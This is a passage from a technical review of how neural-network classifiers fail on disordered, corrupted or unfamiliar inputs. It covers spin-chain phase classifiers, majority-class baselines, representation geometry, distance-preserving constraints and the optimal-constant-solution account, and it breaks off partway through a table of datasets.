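If a share $q_c$ of the test inputs belongs to class $c$, a network that always predicts $c$ has an accuracy of $q_c$. Predicting a single class is therefore a sign of failure only if the true labels vary or the predicted class is wrong. Similarly, the representations of two classes can't merge in a layer if the data contain only one of them.

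For the failing spin-chain network, which labels strongly disordered chains as topological, the question is what phase those chains are really in.

### The phase of a strongly disordered chain

Cybiński and colleagues label a chain topological when the product of its hopping amplitudes between cells, $t_n$, is larger in absolute value than the product of those within cells, $m_n$. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of cells $N$ turns the products into averages:

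$$\frac1N\sum_n \ln|t_n| \;>\; \frac1N\sum_n \ln|m_n| .$$

In a long chain these averages approach their expected values, so the phase depends only on how the amplitudes are distributed.

Mondragon-Shem, Hughes and colleagues (2013), in *Topological Criticality in the Chiral-Symmetric AIII Class at Strong Disorder*, derived the same criterion from the edge state. At zero energy, the amplitude in each cell is $-m_n/t_n$ times the amplitude in the cell before. Over many cells, it shrinks or grows exponentially at the rate

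$$\Lambda^{-1} = \big|\,\mathbb{E}\ln|t| - \mathbb{E}\ln|m|\,\big| ,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the localisation length. At the transition the two means are equal, the rate is zero and the state is no longer confined to an edge. Hilke (2025), in *The disordered Su-Schrieffer-Heeger model*, gives a formula for the decay rate at other energies, which also covers random energies on individual sites.

The label still has meaning under strong disorder. In one series of simulations, Mondragon-Shem and colleagues increased the disorder until localised states filled the energy gap. The winding number stayed at 1 without fluctuating, and dropped abruptly to 0 only when the disorder was increased further.

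For an amplitude spread uniformly over a range of width $D$ around $a$, the mean logarithm is

$$\mathbb{E}\ln|x| = \frac{1}{D}\Big[\big(a+\tfrac D2\big)\ln\big|a+\tfrac D2\big| - \big(a-\tfrac D2\big)\ln\big|a-\tfrac D2\big|\Big] - 1 .$$

The preprint by Cybiński and colleagues gives a width of $2W$ for hopping between cells and $W$ for hopping within them. At the strongest disorder they tested, $W/w = 5$ with $w = 1$, $t$ ranges from $-4$ to $6$ and $m$ from $v-2.5$ to $v+2.5$. At $v = 2$, the top of the tested range, the means are

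$$\mathbb{E}\ln|t| = \frac{6\ln 6 + 4\ln 4}{10} - 1 \approx 0.63, \qquad \mathbb{E}\ln|m| = \frac{4.5\ln 4.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5}{5} - 1 \approx 0.28 .$$

The second mean is even lower for smaller $v$ and falls to $-0.08$ at $v = 0$. Every long chain at this disorder is therefore topological, and a network that always output "topological" would be correct. Chains of about 25 cells, like those in the study, can get the trivial label by chance. A normal approximation suggests that about one in seven would at $v/w = 2$, and fewer than one in a hundred at $v = 0$.

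The result reverses if the doubled disorder is on the hopping within cells. The mean for $t$ is then about zero, while the mean for $m$ is between 0.61 and 0.69. Every long chain is trivial, so giving that same answer for every input would always be wrong.

### Which amplitudes the study used

Several details suggest that the printed amplitudes are not the ones used to produce the results. Cybiński and colleagues write that their phase diagram agrees well with that of Mondragon-Shem and colleagues, which uses a width of $W$ within cells and $W/2$ between them. Huembeli, Dauphin and Wittek (2017) used the same widths in *Identifying Quantum Phase Transitions with Adversarial Neural Networks*, and Dauphin is an author of both machine-learning studies.

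The table compares the three possibilities, using the mean-logarithm rule for long chains. The last column gives the accuracy of the best constant answer over the whole test range, with $v/w$ from 0 to 2 and $W/w$ from 0 to 5.

| Disorder widths | Transition at $W/w = 1$ | At $W/w = 2$ | At $W/w = 3$ | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed: $2W$ between cells, $W$ within | $v/w$ = 0.79 | 1.06 | 1.53 | "topological", 69% |
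| Swapped: $W$ between cells, $2W$ within | 1.14 | 0 | none, all trivial | "trivial", 78% |
| Mondragon-Shem and colleagues: $W/2$ between cells, $W$ within | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.33 | "trivial", 56% |

An appendix to the preprint plots the winding number at $W/w$ of 0, 1, 2 and 3. According to its caption, the transition shifts to $v/w \ge 1$ as disorder increases. The printed amplitudes would instead move the transition down to $v/w = 0.79$ at $W/w = 1$, and swapping them would leave no transition at $W/w = 3$. Only the widths of Mondragon-Shem and colleagues fit the caption at all three nonzero disorder strengths.

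The failing network's accuracy of 52.3% supports the same conclusion. The layer plots suggest that the network labels all strongly disordered chains, about 60% of the test range, as topological. If it does, about 84% of those labels would be correct with the printed amplitudes, which alone contributes 51 percentage points to the accuracy. For a total of 52.3%, the network would then have to misclassify about 96% of the weakly disordered chains, which is hardly credible for a network that does well on regular ones. With the swapped amplitudes, none of the labels at strong disorder would be correct, so the total could not exceed 40%. With the widths of Mondragon-Shem and colleagues, the network would need to classify about 72% of the weakly disordered chains correctly, which is quite plausible.

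The preprint's formula therefore most likely contains a misprint. If so, the disorder is milder than the formula implies, and at $W/w = 2$ hopping between cells varies from $0.5w$ to $1.5w$ rather than from $-w$ to $3w$. Only the code that generated the chains can confirm this, by showing which widths Cybiński and colleagues used.

### What an accuracy of 55% means

The 95 failing networks trained on regular chains averaged 55% on disordered ones, which Cybiński and colleagues describe as only marginally better than a random guess. A constant guess is harder to beat. With the widths of Mondragon-Shem and colleagues, always answering "trivial" scores 56%, so the average failing network does no better. With the printed amplitudes, the average failing network would score 14 percentage points below a constant guess. The finite length of the chains could move these baselines by a few points.

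The networks match the accuracy of a constant answer, but they don't necessarily give one. The network in the layer plots favours "topological" at strong disorder, yet always answering "topological" would score only 44% with the widths of Mondragon-Shem and colleagues. Its 52.3% accuracy must come from a mixture of correct answers at weak disorder and many wrong ones at strong disorder.

The amplitudes also affect how impressive the successful networks are. Suppose a network makes no mistakes below $W/w = 2$ and gives the same answer for everything above it. With the printed amplitudes, it would score about 91% by answering "topological". The successful network in the layer plots scored 91.7%, so it might have learned nothing about strongly disordered chains. With the widths of Mondragon-Shem and colleagues, the best constant answer is "trivial", which would score at most about 77%. The threshold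 for success seems to have been 80%, so with these widths the successful networks must have distinguished the phases at strong disorder to some extent.

The failing network's merged representations need the same check. With the widths of Mondragon-Shem and colleagues, about 57% of long chains at $W/w = 2$ are topological and the rest are trivial. Both classes are well represented, so an overlap between them in the later layers would be a loss of class structure. Above $W/w = 4$, nearly all chains are trivial, so a good classifier should produce a single cluster, and the failing network's mistake is to put that cluster on the wrong side of the boundary. A test for merging therefore has to use chains with $W/w$ below 4, and should report how many of them belong to each phase.

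### When the label itself stops being defined

Yin and Ong present a harder case, random site energies, for which they argue there is no correct label. One class dominated their networks' predictions on these inputs. At a strength of 0.1, mean confidence was only 0.73, compared with 0.997 for random hopping.

The argument by Yin and Ong starts from the chain's symmetry. With hopping alone, the particle moves only between the first sites of cells and the second sites. This "chiral" symmetry confines $h(k)$ to a plane, so its winding number, the number of times its path goes round the origin, can't change unless the path crosses the origin. Site energies add another dimension, which lets the path move past the origin without crossing it. The winding number is then no longer conserved and no longer fixes the number of zero-energy edge states. Yin and Ong conclude that the chain has become an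 Anderson insulator, in which disorder localises the states, and that the networks' failure is physically correct.

The argument is sound for the exact winding number, but less convincing as an account of what a network could reasonably be expected to do. At a strength of 0.1, each site energy lies between $-0.05$ and $0.05$, so no energy level can move by more than 0.05. In the chain that Yin and Ong use to illustrate the loss of edge states, the other levels start about 0.9 away from zero. The edge states therefore stay near the middle of the gap and mix only slightly with the rest, even though their energies are no longer exactly zero. A physicist could still count them and assign the chain the winding number of its clean counterpart. The networks' answers are often wrong by that approximate label.

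When Yin and Ong combined random hopping of strength 1 with site energies of strength 0.01, the networks' maps broke up. Raising the site energies to 0.1 and then 1 made relatively little further difference. The energy gap can't have closed at 0.01, but the input may already have changed substantially, which suggests that this change could explain the abrupt failure.

The input is a correlation matrix computed with half of the energy levels filled. In a clean chain, the states near zero energy are shared between the two ends, so filling half of them leaves both ends equally occupied. Even tiny site energies can give one end a slightly lower energy than the other, in which case the particle sits at that end and the other is empty. The corresponding matrix entries then change greatly, however weak the disorder. This would produce a sudden failure at 0.01 and little change afterwards, but it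 is a prediction from the physics of the chain that Yin and Ong do not test. One test would be to compare networks' outputs for chains with the left end occupied and chains with the right end occupied.

Random hopping preserves the symmetry, so the winding number is still defined, but mean confidence fell from 0.965 at a strength of 1 to 0.80 at 3 and 0.72 at 5. The last value is slightly lower than the 0.73 for weak site energies, which leave the input without an exact label. A user therefore couldn't tell from low confidence alone whether an input was hard to classify or had no exact label.

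Yin and Ong's maps also don't show that any individual network predicts a single class. For each point on a map, Yin and Ong averaged the probabilities from ten networks and 50 random chains, then took the class with the highest average. Suppose the outputs are split 45% for class 0 and 55% for class 1 where the clean winding number is 0, and 45% for class 2 and 55% for class 1 where it is 2. The averaged map would show class 1 in both regions, although nearly half the individual predictions in each were correct. In the actual results for site energies of 0.1, classes other than the winning one received 27% of the probability on average. A histogram of each network's predictions would show how often it predicted each class.

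The study also does not show at what depth the failure occurs, because it contains no representations from the networks' layers. Its PCA plot shows only the input matrices, with two components explaining 71.3% of the variance. Chains with site disorder already differ from clean ones in that plot, which does not match the account in which class structure is lost in the deeper layers.

### Predicting the majority class

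A network can also look robust because it has learned to give the most common answer. In *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models*, Zhu, Qiao and Ran (2026) trained networks to work out which of 12 magnetic spins interact, given how each spin's average magnetisation changes over time. In the main experiment, 25 of the 66 pairs of spins interact and 41 do not, so answering "no interaction" for every pair scores $41/66 = 62.1\%$.

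They simulated 35,000 records at a temperature of 1, spread over 10 to 50 patterns of links. They then tested the networks on new records from the same patterns, on unseen patterns, and on the training patterns at temperatures from 0.05 to 100. The networks included a three-layer convolutional network and a Transformer, in which every part of the input can directly influence every other part.

At low temperatures the convolutional network seemed the more stable of the two. Its accuracy stayed near 63%, while the Transformer's fell from about 90% at the training temperature to about 75% at 0.05. But the convolutional network predicted only about 3 links per system and the Transformer about 21. These counts make it possible to work out how many links each network found. If a network predicts $k$ links and $x$ of them are real, it also gets $41-(k-x)$ of the unlinked pairs right, so

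$$\text{correct answers} = x + 41 - (k-x) = 41 + 2x - k .$$

An accuracy of 63% is about 41.6 correct answers, which with $k = 3$ gives $x \approx 2$ of the 25 real links found by the convolutional network. For the apparently less stable Transformer, at a temperature of 0.05, the same calculation gives about 15.

The results on unseen patterns are even more misleading. As the number of training patterns rose from 10 to 50, the convolutional network's accuracy on unseen patterns improved from about 56% to about 61%. Over the same range, the number of links it predicted on familiar patterns dropped from about 18 to about 3. If a network places $k$ links at random, it expects $25k/66$ of them to be real, and its expected accuracy is

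$$\frac{41 - k\,(1 - 50/66)}{66} .$$

This comes to 55.5% for 18 links and 61.0% for 3. If the network predicted similar numbers of links on unseen patterns, its whole improvement could have come from predicting fewer links, without locating them any better. Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, based on the link counts and on accuracy that never clearly exceeds the no-link baseline.

The preference for "no link" can't be a response to unfamiliar inputs, since it already appears on familiar patterns. It is closer to what training would encourage in a network that can extract little from its input. A network that ignores its input minimises the average loss by giving each pair a link probability of about $25/66 \approx 0.38$ (the optimal constant solution), which counts as "no link" because it is below one half.

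To test whether the imbalance was responsible, Zhu and colleagues repeated the temperature experiment with 33 links among the 66 pairs, so that always answering "no link" would be only 50% accurate. Several of the networks then predicted close to the right number of links over a wide range of temperatures, although their accuracy still fell as the temperature moved away from the training value. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the shortage of predicted links depends on both the network's design and the balance of the classes. They report only the networks' outputs, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the representations of linked and unlinked pairs also merged inside the convolutional network.

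## Where corrupted and unfamiliar images land in representation space

The spin-chain evidence comes from a single failing network with thousands of parameters. If class structure is generally lost in the later layers when convolutional networks fail, the same pattern should appear in image classifiers.

A network can misplace a corrupted image of a known class, because the image belongs in that class's cluster. An unfamiliar image comes from a class absent from training and has no correct cluster, so its position is only indirect evidence about generalisation.

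### Corrupted images in successive layers

The usual test sets are ordinary test images with artificial damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet images. Researchers use similar sets for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

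Many studies report accuracy on these sets, but few follow the images through a network's layers. In *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Fuchs, Knoll and Pernkopf (2021) plotted average activation maps for the first five layers of a ResNet-20 trained on MNIST. Impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, seemed to grow from layer to layer. Fuchs and colleagues then applied a correction that sorts a layer's activations and moves them towards the average sorted activations of the training data. With the correction, the noise shrank, and the maps of brightened digits stayed close to those of clean ones.

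Without the correction, brightened digits caused severe failures in networks with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each activation and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, both fixed during training. If every pixel brightens by $\delta$, the output of a first-layer filter whose weights sum to $s$ rises by $\delta s$, and its normalised value rises by $\delta s/\sigma$. The later layers then receive activations outside the range they were trained on. Group normalisation instead computes the mean and standard deviation from each input, which removes much of this shift.

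| Test images | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, brightness | 26.1% | 99.4% |
| MNIST, fog | 20.4% | 97.3% |
| MNIST, impulse noise | 37.9% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, average over the test set | 73.0% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet, average over corruptions | 44.2% | 47.3% |

On MNIST, much of the failure depends on the type of normalisation, and the disturbance can start in the first layer. This conflicts with the view that early layers represent changed inputs much like clean ones. On larger photographs, the choice of normalisation matters far less, so something else must cause most of the errors. The activation maps cover only the first five of twenty layers, and Fuchs and colleagues judged them by eye, so the maps don't establish what happens in the later layers.

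Two recent papers test networks on corrupted images, but neither measures the distance from those images to each class cluster. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) tested a ResNet-18 on photographs of pets with increasing noise and blur. It divided the channels feeding the classifier into two groups and measured how much the groups' contributions reinforce or cancel each other. The contributions cancelled more at the strongest corruption, and a change in the angle between them accounted for 83% of the shift. The paper does not establish what causes this in the earlier convolutional blocks. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) tests five architectures on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but computes its geometric measures on clean images.

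*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) describes a method that could help fill this gap and tests it on inputs including noisy ones. The method links representations that lie within a chosen distance of one another, then tracks which classes the connected groups contain as that distance grows. If a layer merged the classes of noisy images, a single group would contain images of several classes even at short distances. If the layer instead broke the classes up, the images of each class would be spread over several groups.

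### Predicted labels on corrupted images

There is better evidence that corruption can shift predictions towards one class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports that a ResNet56 was 93.7% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but only 41.6% accurate under Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The network was much more accurate on frogs than on other classes, and it labelled many images of other classes as frogs.

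That is still well short of single-class prediction. Suppose there are $C$ equally common classes and a share $p$ of the images receives the most popular label. At most $1/C$ of all images can be correct with that label, and at most $1-p$ with any other, so

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac1C + (1-p), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p \le 1 + \frac1C - \text{accuracy}.$$

The network classified 41.6% of the noisy images correctly, so with ten classes it can have labelled at most about 68% of them as frogs. For the brightened MNIST digits, where accuracy was 26.1%, the limit is about 84%. The true shares may be much lower.

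Corruption can also cause errors that fall into different classes instead of a single one. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, used a varied pool of classifiers to label corrupted images. In their examples, the new label depends on both the image and the type of corruption. Lower contrast hides the details that distinguish a dog from a cat, while impulse noise closes the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looks like an 8.

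In another of their examples, a photograph of a bird comes to resemble a frog among vegetation as noise increases. This suggests that a network could label noisy images "frog" without losing class structure. If it treats speckled texture as evidence for "frog", noise adds that evidence to every image. The representations might then all shift towards the frog side of the boundary while birds and ships stay distinct from each other. A probe trained on the later-layer representations of noisy images could distinguish such a shift from a real merging of the classes.

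### Unfamiliar images that overlap a training class

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) give an example close to single-class mapping for images of unknown classes. They trained a small convolutional network (LeNet) on three classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, then showed it handwritten digits. When one of the three classes was ankle boots, the network consistently placed the digits with the boots in its last hidden layer.

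The paper plots four of these digits. The network classified each with a confidence of 1.0, and their activation vectors were about as long as those of the training images. Each digit's vector had a highest cosine of 0.53 to 0.62 with the class weight vectors, compared with 0.62 to 0.70 for the training images. With a different set of three clothing classes, two of the four plotted digits received confidences of only 0.60 and 0.88. Where an unfamiliar image lands therefore depends on both the image and the features the network has learned.

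To estimate how often overlap causes detection to fail, Pearce and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five image datasets and tested each network on the other four. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one (50% is chance). A score based on the classifier's output probabilities averaged 88.4%, and a density model fitted to the last hidden layer averaged 92.6%.

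Pearce and colleagues attribute the difference of 4.2 points to unfamiliar images that lie away from the training data but still receive high confidence. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap with training images, but this figure includes any shortcomings of the density model, so overlap may account for less. It ranged from 0.5 points for networks trained on MNIST to 17.5 for those trained on CIFAR-100. The calculation doesn't show whether the overlapping images joined one class cluster or many.

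A broader claim comes from Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, who argues that deep layers map arbitrary inputs onto the "manifolds" (curved surfaces) that the network learned in training. Badger recorded a layer's output for a target image $a$, then started from a random image $a_0$ and repeatedly adjusted it to bring its output closer to the target's:

$$a_{n+1} = a_n - \epsilon\,\nabla_{a_n}\sum_i \big|O_\ell(a)_i - O_\ell(a_n)_i\big| .$$

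Here $O_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$ and $\epsilon$ is the step size. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the early layers gave a near-perfect copy of a photograph of a Dalmatian, while the last two blocks produced a dog with a different pattern of spots. In an untrained network, the outputs could become nearly identical while the images grew further apart, so very different images can share almost the same representation.

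The main evidence for the claim about manifolds comes from a ResNet50 trained on 10,000 images of random noise, each with a random label from 100 classes. When Badger reconstructed a photograph of a Tesla coil from this network's middle and deeper layers, the reconstructions looked like the training noise. Reconstructions from the early layers of an ImageNet-trained network showed the coil clearly, although its training images included no Tesla coils. The noise-trained network evidently retained less recoverable information about the photograph.

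That is weaker than showing that the photograph's representation lies among those of the training noise. The search starts from random noise, and if many images share a representation, it may stop at a noisy one even though the original photograph would match at least as well. With the smoothing that Badger usually applied, the reconstructions for this network did not closely match the target's output. Without smoothing, they matched closely and looked similar. Measuring the distance between the photograph's representation and those of the training images would test the claim directly. Even if the claim is right, a learned manifold can contain many classes, so landing on it doesn't imply that inputs are mapped to a single class.

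### Unfamiliar images away from the class clusters

In other experiments, unfamiliar images land where the classifier's confidence is low. Pearce and colleagues trained a LeNet on three classes of MNIST digits and tested it on Fashion-MNIST. In a PCA plot of the last hidden layer, fitted to both datasets together, the digits formed three separate clusters and the clothing images fell in the low-confidence region between them. Out-of-distribution detection reached an AUROC of 98.6%.

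Their explanation is that images of clothing contain few of the patterns that filters trained on digits respond to, or contain them in unusual combinations, so the activation vectors are shorter or point away from every class. The arrangement of the classes matters too. Pearce and colleagues fixed the classifier's weight vectors in different positions, then trained the rest of the network. Evenly spread vectors gave an AUROC of 98.9%, but three uneven arrangements gave only 70% to 74%, though accuracy on digits stayed above 99% in every case.

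Networks with more convolutional layers were also better at distinguishing MNIST images from Fashion-MNIST images, even after accuracy on familiar images had levelled off. So extra layers don't necessarily make unfamiliar images more likely to resemble a training class. But this result compares separate networks rather than successive layers of one network, and it involves no corrupted digits.

This result seems to contradict that of Mukhoti and colleagues, whose LeNet gave overlapping densities for digits and clothing. But their training set included deliberately ambiguous digits, such as shapes between a 1 and a 7, which belong between the class clusters. If clothing also falls between the clusters, it would overlap the ambiguous digits in their network but lie in an almost empty region in a network trained on clear digits. Clothing could therefore be in much the same place in both experiments.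 Neither paper tests this, and the networks also differ in the number of training classes.

A third result concerns direction. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2024), in *NECO*, trained a ResNet-18 and a transformer on CIFAR-10 and measured the penultimate layer's response to CIFAR-100 and to photographs of house numbers (SVHN). As training continued, the mean representation of the unfamiliar images became nearly perpendicular to the means of the training classes. Their measure is the average absolute cosine,

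$$\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{|\langle \mu_c, \mu_{\mathrm{OOD}}\rangle|}{\lVert\mu_c\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\mathrm{OOD}}\rVert},$$

where $\mu_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ is the mean of all the unfamiliar representations.

This measure can be low even when every unfamiliar image lies close to a training class. In the earlier example with class means at $(4,0)$ and $(-4,0)$, suppose half the unfamiliar images fall at $(4,1)$ and half at $(-4,1)$. Their mean is $(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to both class means, yet each image is one unit from a class mean.

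Averaging over classes can also hide the fact that unfamiliar images each map to a single class. Suppose the means of the $C$ classes have the equal angles of neural collapse, and every unfamiliar image lands exactly on one of these means. Each image then has a cosine of 1 with that mean and $-1/(C-1)$ with each of the others, so the average absolute cosine is $2/C$, which is 0.2 for ten classes and 0.02 for a hundred. Reporting the largest cosine as well as the average would remove this ambiguity.

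Ben Ammar and colleagues also score individual images, using

$$\mathrm{NECO}(x) = \frac{\lVert P\,h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)\rVert},$$

where $P$ projects the representation onto the leading principal components of the training data. A low score means that most of the vector points in directions that familiar images hardly use. With a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet-18 still accepted 57.8% of CIFAR-100 images and 20.4% of house numbers. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the number of components that worked best for each unfamiliar dataset. Many individual images therefore don't stand out in direction, even though their mean is nearly perpendicular to the class means.

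The three findings are compatible, because they come from different datasets and some concern averages while others concern individual images. A perpendicular direction can also produce low confidence. If $h(x)$ is perpendicular to every class's weight vector, all the inner products are zero and the class scores differ only by the constants $b_c$. Confidence is then low, but all such images receive the same label, that of the class with the largest $b_c$. Images from many sources could therefore share a label without lying near that class's cluster.

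Ben Ammar and colleagues also tested three transformers on ImageNet-C, multiplying the score by the highest class score. At the same 95% threshold, the transformers accepted 63% to 70% of the corrupted images as familiar, but only 3% to 42% of photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. Corrupted images were therefore more likely to be classified as familiar than images of unknown classes. This would be expected if corrupted images stay near the training clusters, but the score doesn't measure whether each image is near the correct cluster.

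### Preserving distances between inputs

If feature collapse is the problem, one remedy is to stop a network from mapping very different inputs to nearly the same representation. Mukhoti and colleagues set out a two-sided ("bi-Lipschitz") constraint for this purpose:

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; d_F\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1,x_2).$$

Here $d_I$ measures distance between inputs, $d_F$ measures distance between their representations, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps the representations of different inputs apart, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a very large change in the representation.

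Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, help to satisfy both bounds. Suppose a block computes $x + g(x)$, and $g$ can stretch distances by a factor of at most $L < 1$. By the triangle inequality,

$$(1-L)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert (x_1+g(x_1))-(x_2+g(x_2))\rVert \;\le\; (1+L)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert .$$

Spectral normalisation keeps $L$ low by limiting how far each layer's weights can stretch a vector, but the guarantee weakens with depth. With $L = 0.5$, the bounds for eight blocks allow distances to shrink to as little as 0.4% of their original size or grow by a factor of up to about 26.

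A complete classifier can't satisfy the lower bound for all inputs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 has 512, and any continuous map from a full 3,072-dimensional region to 512 dimensions gives some different inputs the same output. Spectral normalisation and residual connections help the network preserve distances, but they don't guarantee it.

The constraint suits detection better than generalisation. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 moves it about $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$ from the original. With $K_L = 0.5$, the representations of the two images must be at least about 2.8 apart, even though an ideal classifier would treat the images alike. The lower bound preserves irrelevant differences as well as relevant ones. It can also hold while the classifier mislabels every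 noisy image, because it restricts how close representations can be but not which side of a decision boundary they fall on.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared an ordinary Wide-ResNet with one that used spectral normalisation and a density score, and found a gain only in detection. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers rose from 94.4% to 97.9%, while accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 95.98% and 95.97%. Because both the network and the detection score changed, the improvement can't be attributed entirely to spectral normalisation.

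Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, also studied generalisation. For two methods that estimate uncertainty from a single pass through the network, they compared versions with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with the full two-sided constraint. The changed inputs included coloured MNIST digits and corrupted CIFAR images.

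The full constraint reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. It improved detection on simpler tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a medical image dataset. It also worsened classification of changed inputs. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features can interfere with predicting the label when they are preserved. For example, a network trained on ordinary MNIST digits classifies coloured ones better if it discards colour, but the constraint pushes it to keep colour.

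Training the network to reconstruct its input from its representation did not prevent feature collapse or improve detection. It helped with coloured digits but not with more complex images.

If feature collapse in general caused poor generalisation, reducing it should have improved accuracy on changed inputs, so these results count against that explanation. They don't rule out harm from single-class mapping in particular. The constraint acts on all differences between inputs, so the harm from keeping noise or colour could outweigh any benefit from keeping the classes apart. Limiting how far each layer can stretch distances may also make it harder for a network to learn useful features. A more specific test would penalise a network only when corrupted images of different classes come close together in the later layers, and let it place a clean image and its corrupted version at the same point.

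## Weakening of the input signal until constant terms decide the output

A network can give every changed input the same label without placing any of them near a training class. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds constants called biases, which are the same for every input. If the weighted part becomes small enough, the biases determine the output, and the label no longer depends on the input.

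Kang, Setlur and colleagues proposed this mechanism in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023, published at ICLR 2024). They observed that predictions often move towards a fixed default as inputs become less like the training data. The default is close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which they call the optimal constant solution (OCS).

### The optimal constant solution

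The OCS is the output that minimises the average training loss $\mathcal L$ when every input has to receive the same output:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal L(f, y_i).$$

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of training examples in class $c$, and $p_c$ the probability that the constant output gives to that class. The average loss is then

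$$-\sum_c \pi_c\log p_c \;=\; -\sum_c \pi_c\log\pi_c \;+\; \sum_c \pi_c\log\frac{\pi_c}{p_c}.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $p$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $\pi$, which is never negative and is zero only when $p_c = \pi_c$ for every class. The OCS is therefore $\pi$, the class shares. If the training set is 60% cats and 40% dogs, the OCS gives every image a 60% probability of being a cat. For squared error, the OCS is the mean training label, and for a network that predicts a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of the training labels.

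A network that reaches the OCS can still give different inputs different labels. If the classes are equally common, they all have the same score at the OCS, and the label depends on the small differences that remain. If one class is more common, as "no link" was in the magnetic-spin experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the network assigns that class to every input once the differences between inputs are too small to overcome its higher score.

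### How the signal shrinks

In the notation of Kang and colleagues, a layer computes $\sigma(W_i\phi_i(x)+b_i)$, where $\phi_i(x)$ is the representation entering layer $i$, $W_i$ the weights, $b_i$ the biases and $\sigma$ the nonlinearity. The input affects the result only through $W_i\phi_i(x)$. Any weight matrix has a set of perpendicular directions $v_k$ with strengths $s_k$ (its singular values) such that

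$$\lVert W\phi\rVert^2 = \sum_k s_k^2\,\langle v_k,\phi\rangle^2 .$$

If only a few strengths are large, only the part of $\phi$ along those few directions has much effect.

Training tends to produce weights like this and to align the representations of training inputs mostly with the strong directions. It does not force the representations of changed inputs to align with them too. Suppose a layer has one strong direction, with $s=2$, and one weak direction, with $s=0.1$. A representation of length 1 along the strong direction gives an output of length 2. If it is turned 60 degrees towards the weak direction, the output has length about 1. If this halving recurred in five successive layers, about 3% of the signal would remain, while the biases would keep their full size.

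Kang and colleagues looked for this pattern in a four-layer network trained on MNIST and tested on rotated digits, and in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on noisy images. They divided the average squared length of $W_i\phi_i(x)$ for changed inputs by the same average for training inputs. In the later layers, this ratio fell consistently as rotation or noise increased, and the fall became more pronounced with depth. They also measured the share of each representation that lies along the strong directions,

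$$\frac{\lVert V V^\top \phi_j(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_j(x)\rVert^2},$$

where the columns of $V$ are the strongest $v_k$ of layer $j$. This share dropped too.

Setting the weighted signal at a late layer $k$ to zero and computing the rest of the network from the biases alone gives the default output, $g_{k+1}(\sigma(b_k))$, where $g_{k+1}$ denotes the remaining layers. This output was close to the optimal constant solution (OCS) for both cross-entropy and squared error. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet photographs showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions. Smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or no normalisation also showed these trends.

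Shrinkage that appears mainly in the later layers is consistent with class structure being lost there. But the shrinkage measurements are averages over inputs, and they don't show whether the classes merge. Uniform shrinkage leaves the ratio of between-class to within-class variance unchanged. Kang and colleagues also did not test whether rescaling the shrunken features to their normal length reduces the errors, so the shrinkage could accompany the errors without causing them.

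A strongly shrunken representation in the penultimate layer lies near the zero vector. If the class means have equal lengths, the zero vector is equally far from all of them, so this mechanism differs from single-class mapping. A PCA plot would show the shrunken inputs as a separate group. The centre of the plot is usually not the zero vector, because PCA subtracts the mean, but researchers could project the zero vector into the plot as an extra point.

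### Predictions on eight datasets

Kang and colleagues tested whether predictions approach the OCS on eight training datasets, repeating the training five times.

| Training data | Changed test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | artificial corruptions | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | artistic renditions and, separately, sketches | ResNet50 |
| OfficeHome, product images | photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
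| BREEDS living-17 | new subclasses of the same classes | ResNet18 |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | new subclasses of the same classes | ResNet18 |
| Skin-lesion images | patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
| UTKFace, faces labelled by age | Gaussian blur | VGG-style |
| Amazon reviews | reviews by other users | DistilBERT, a text transformer |

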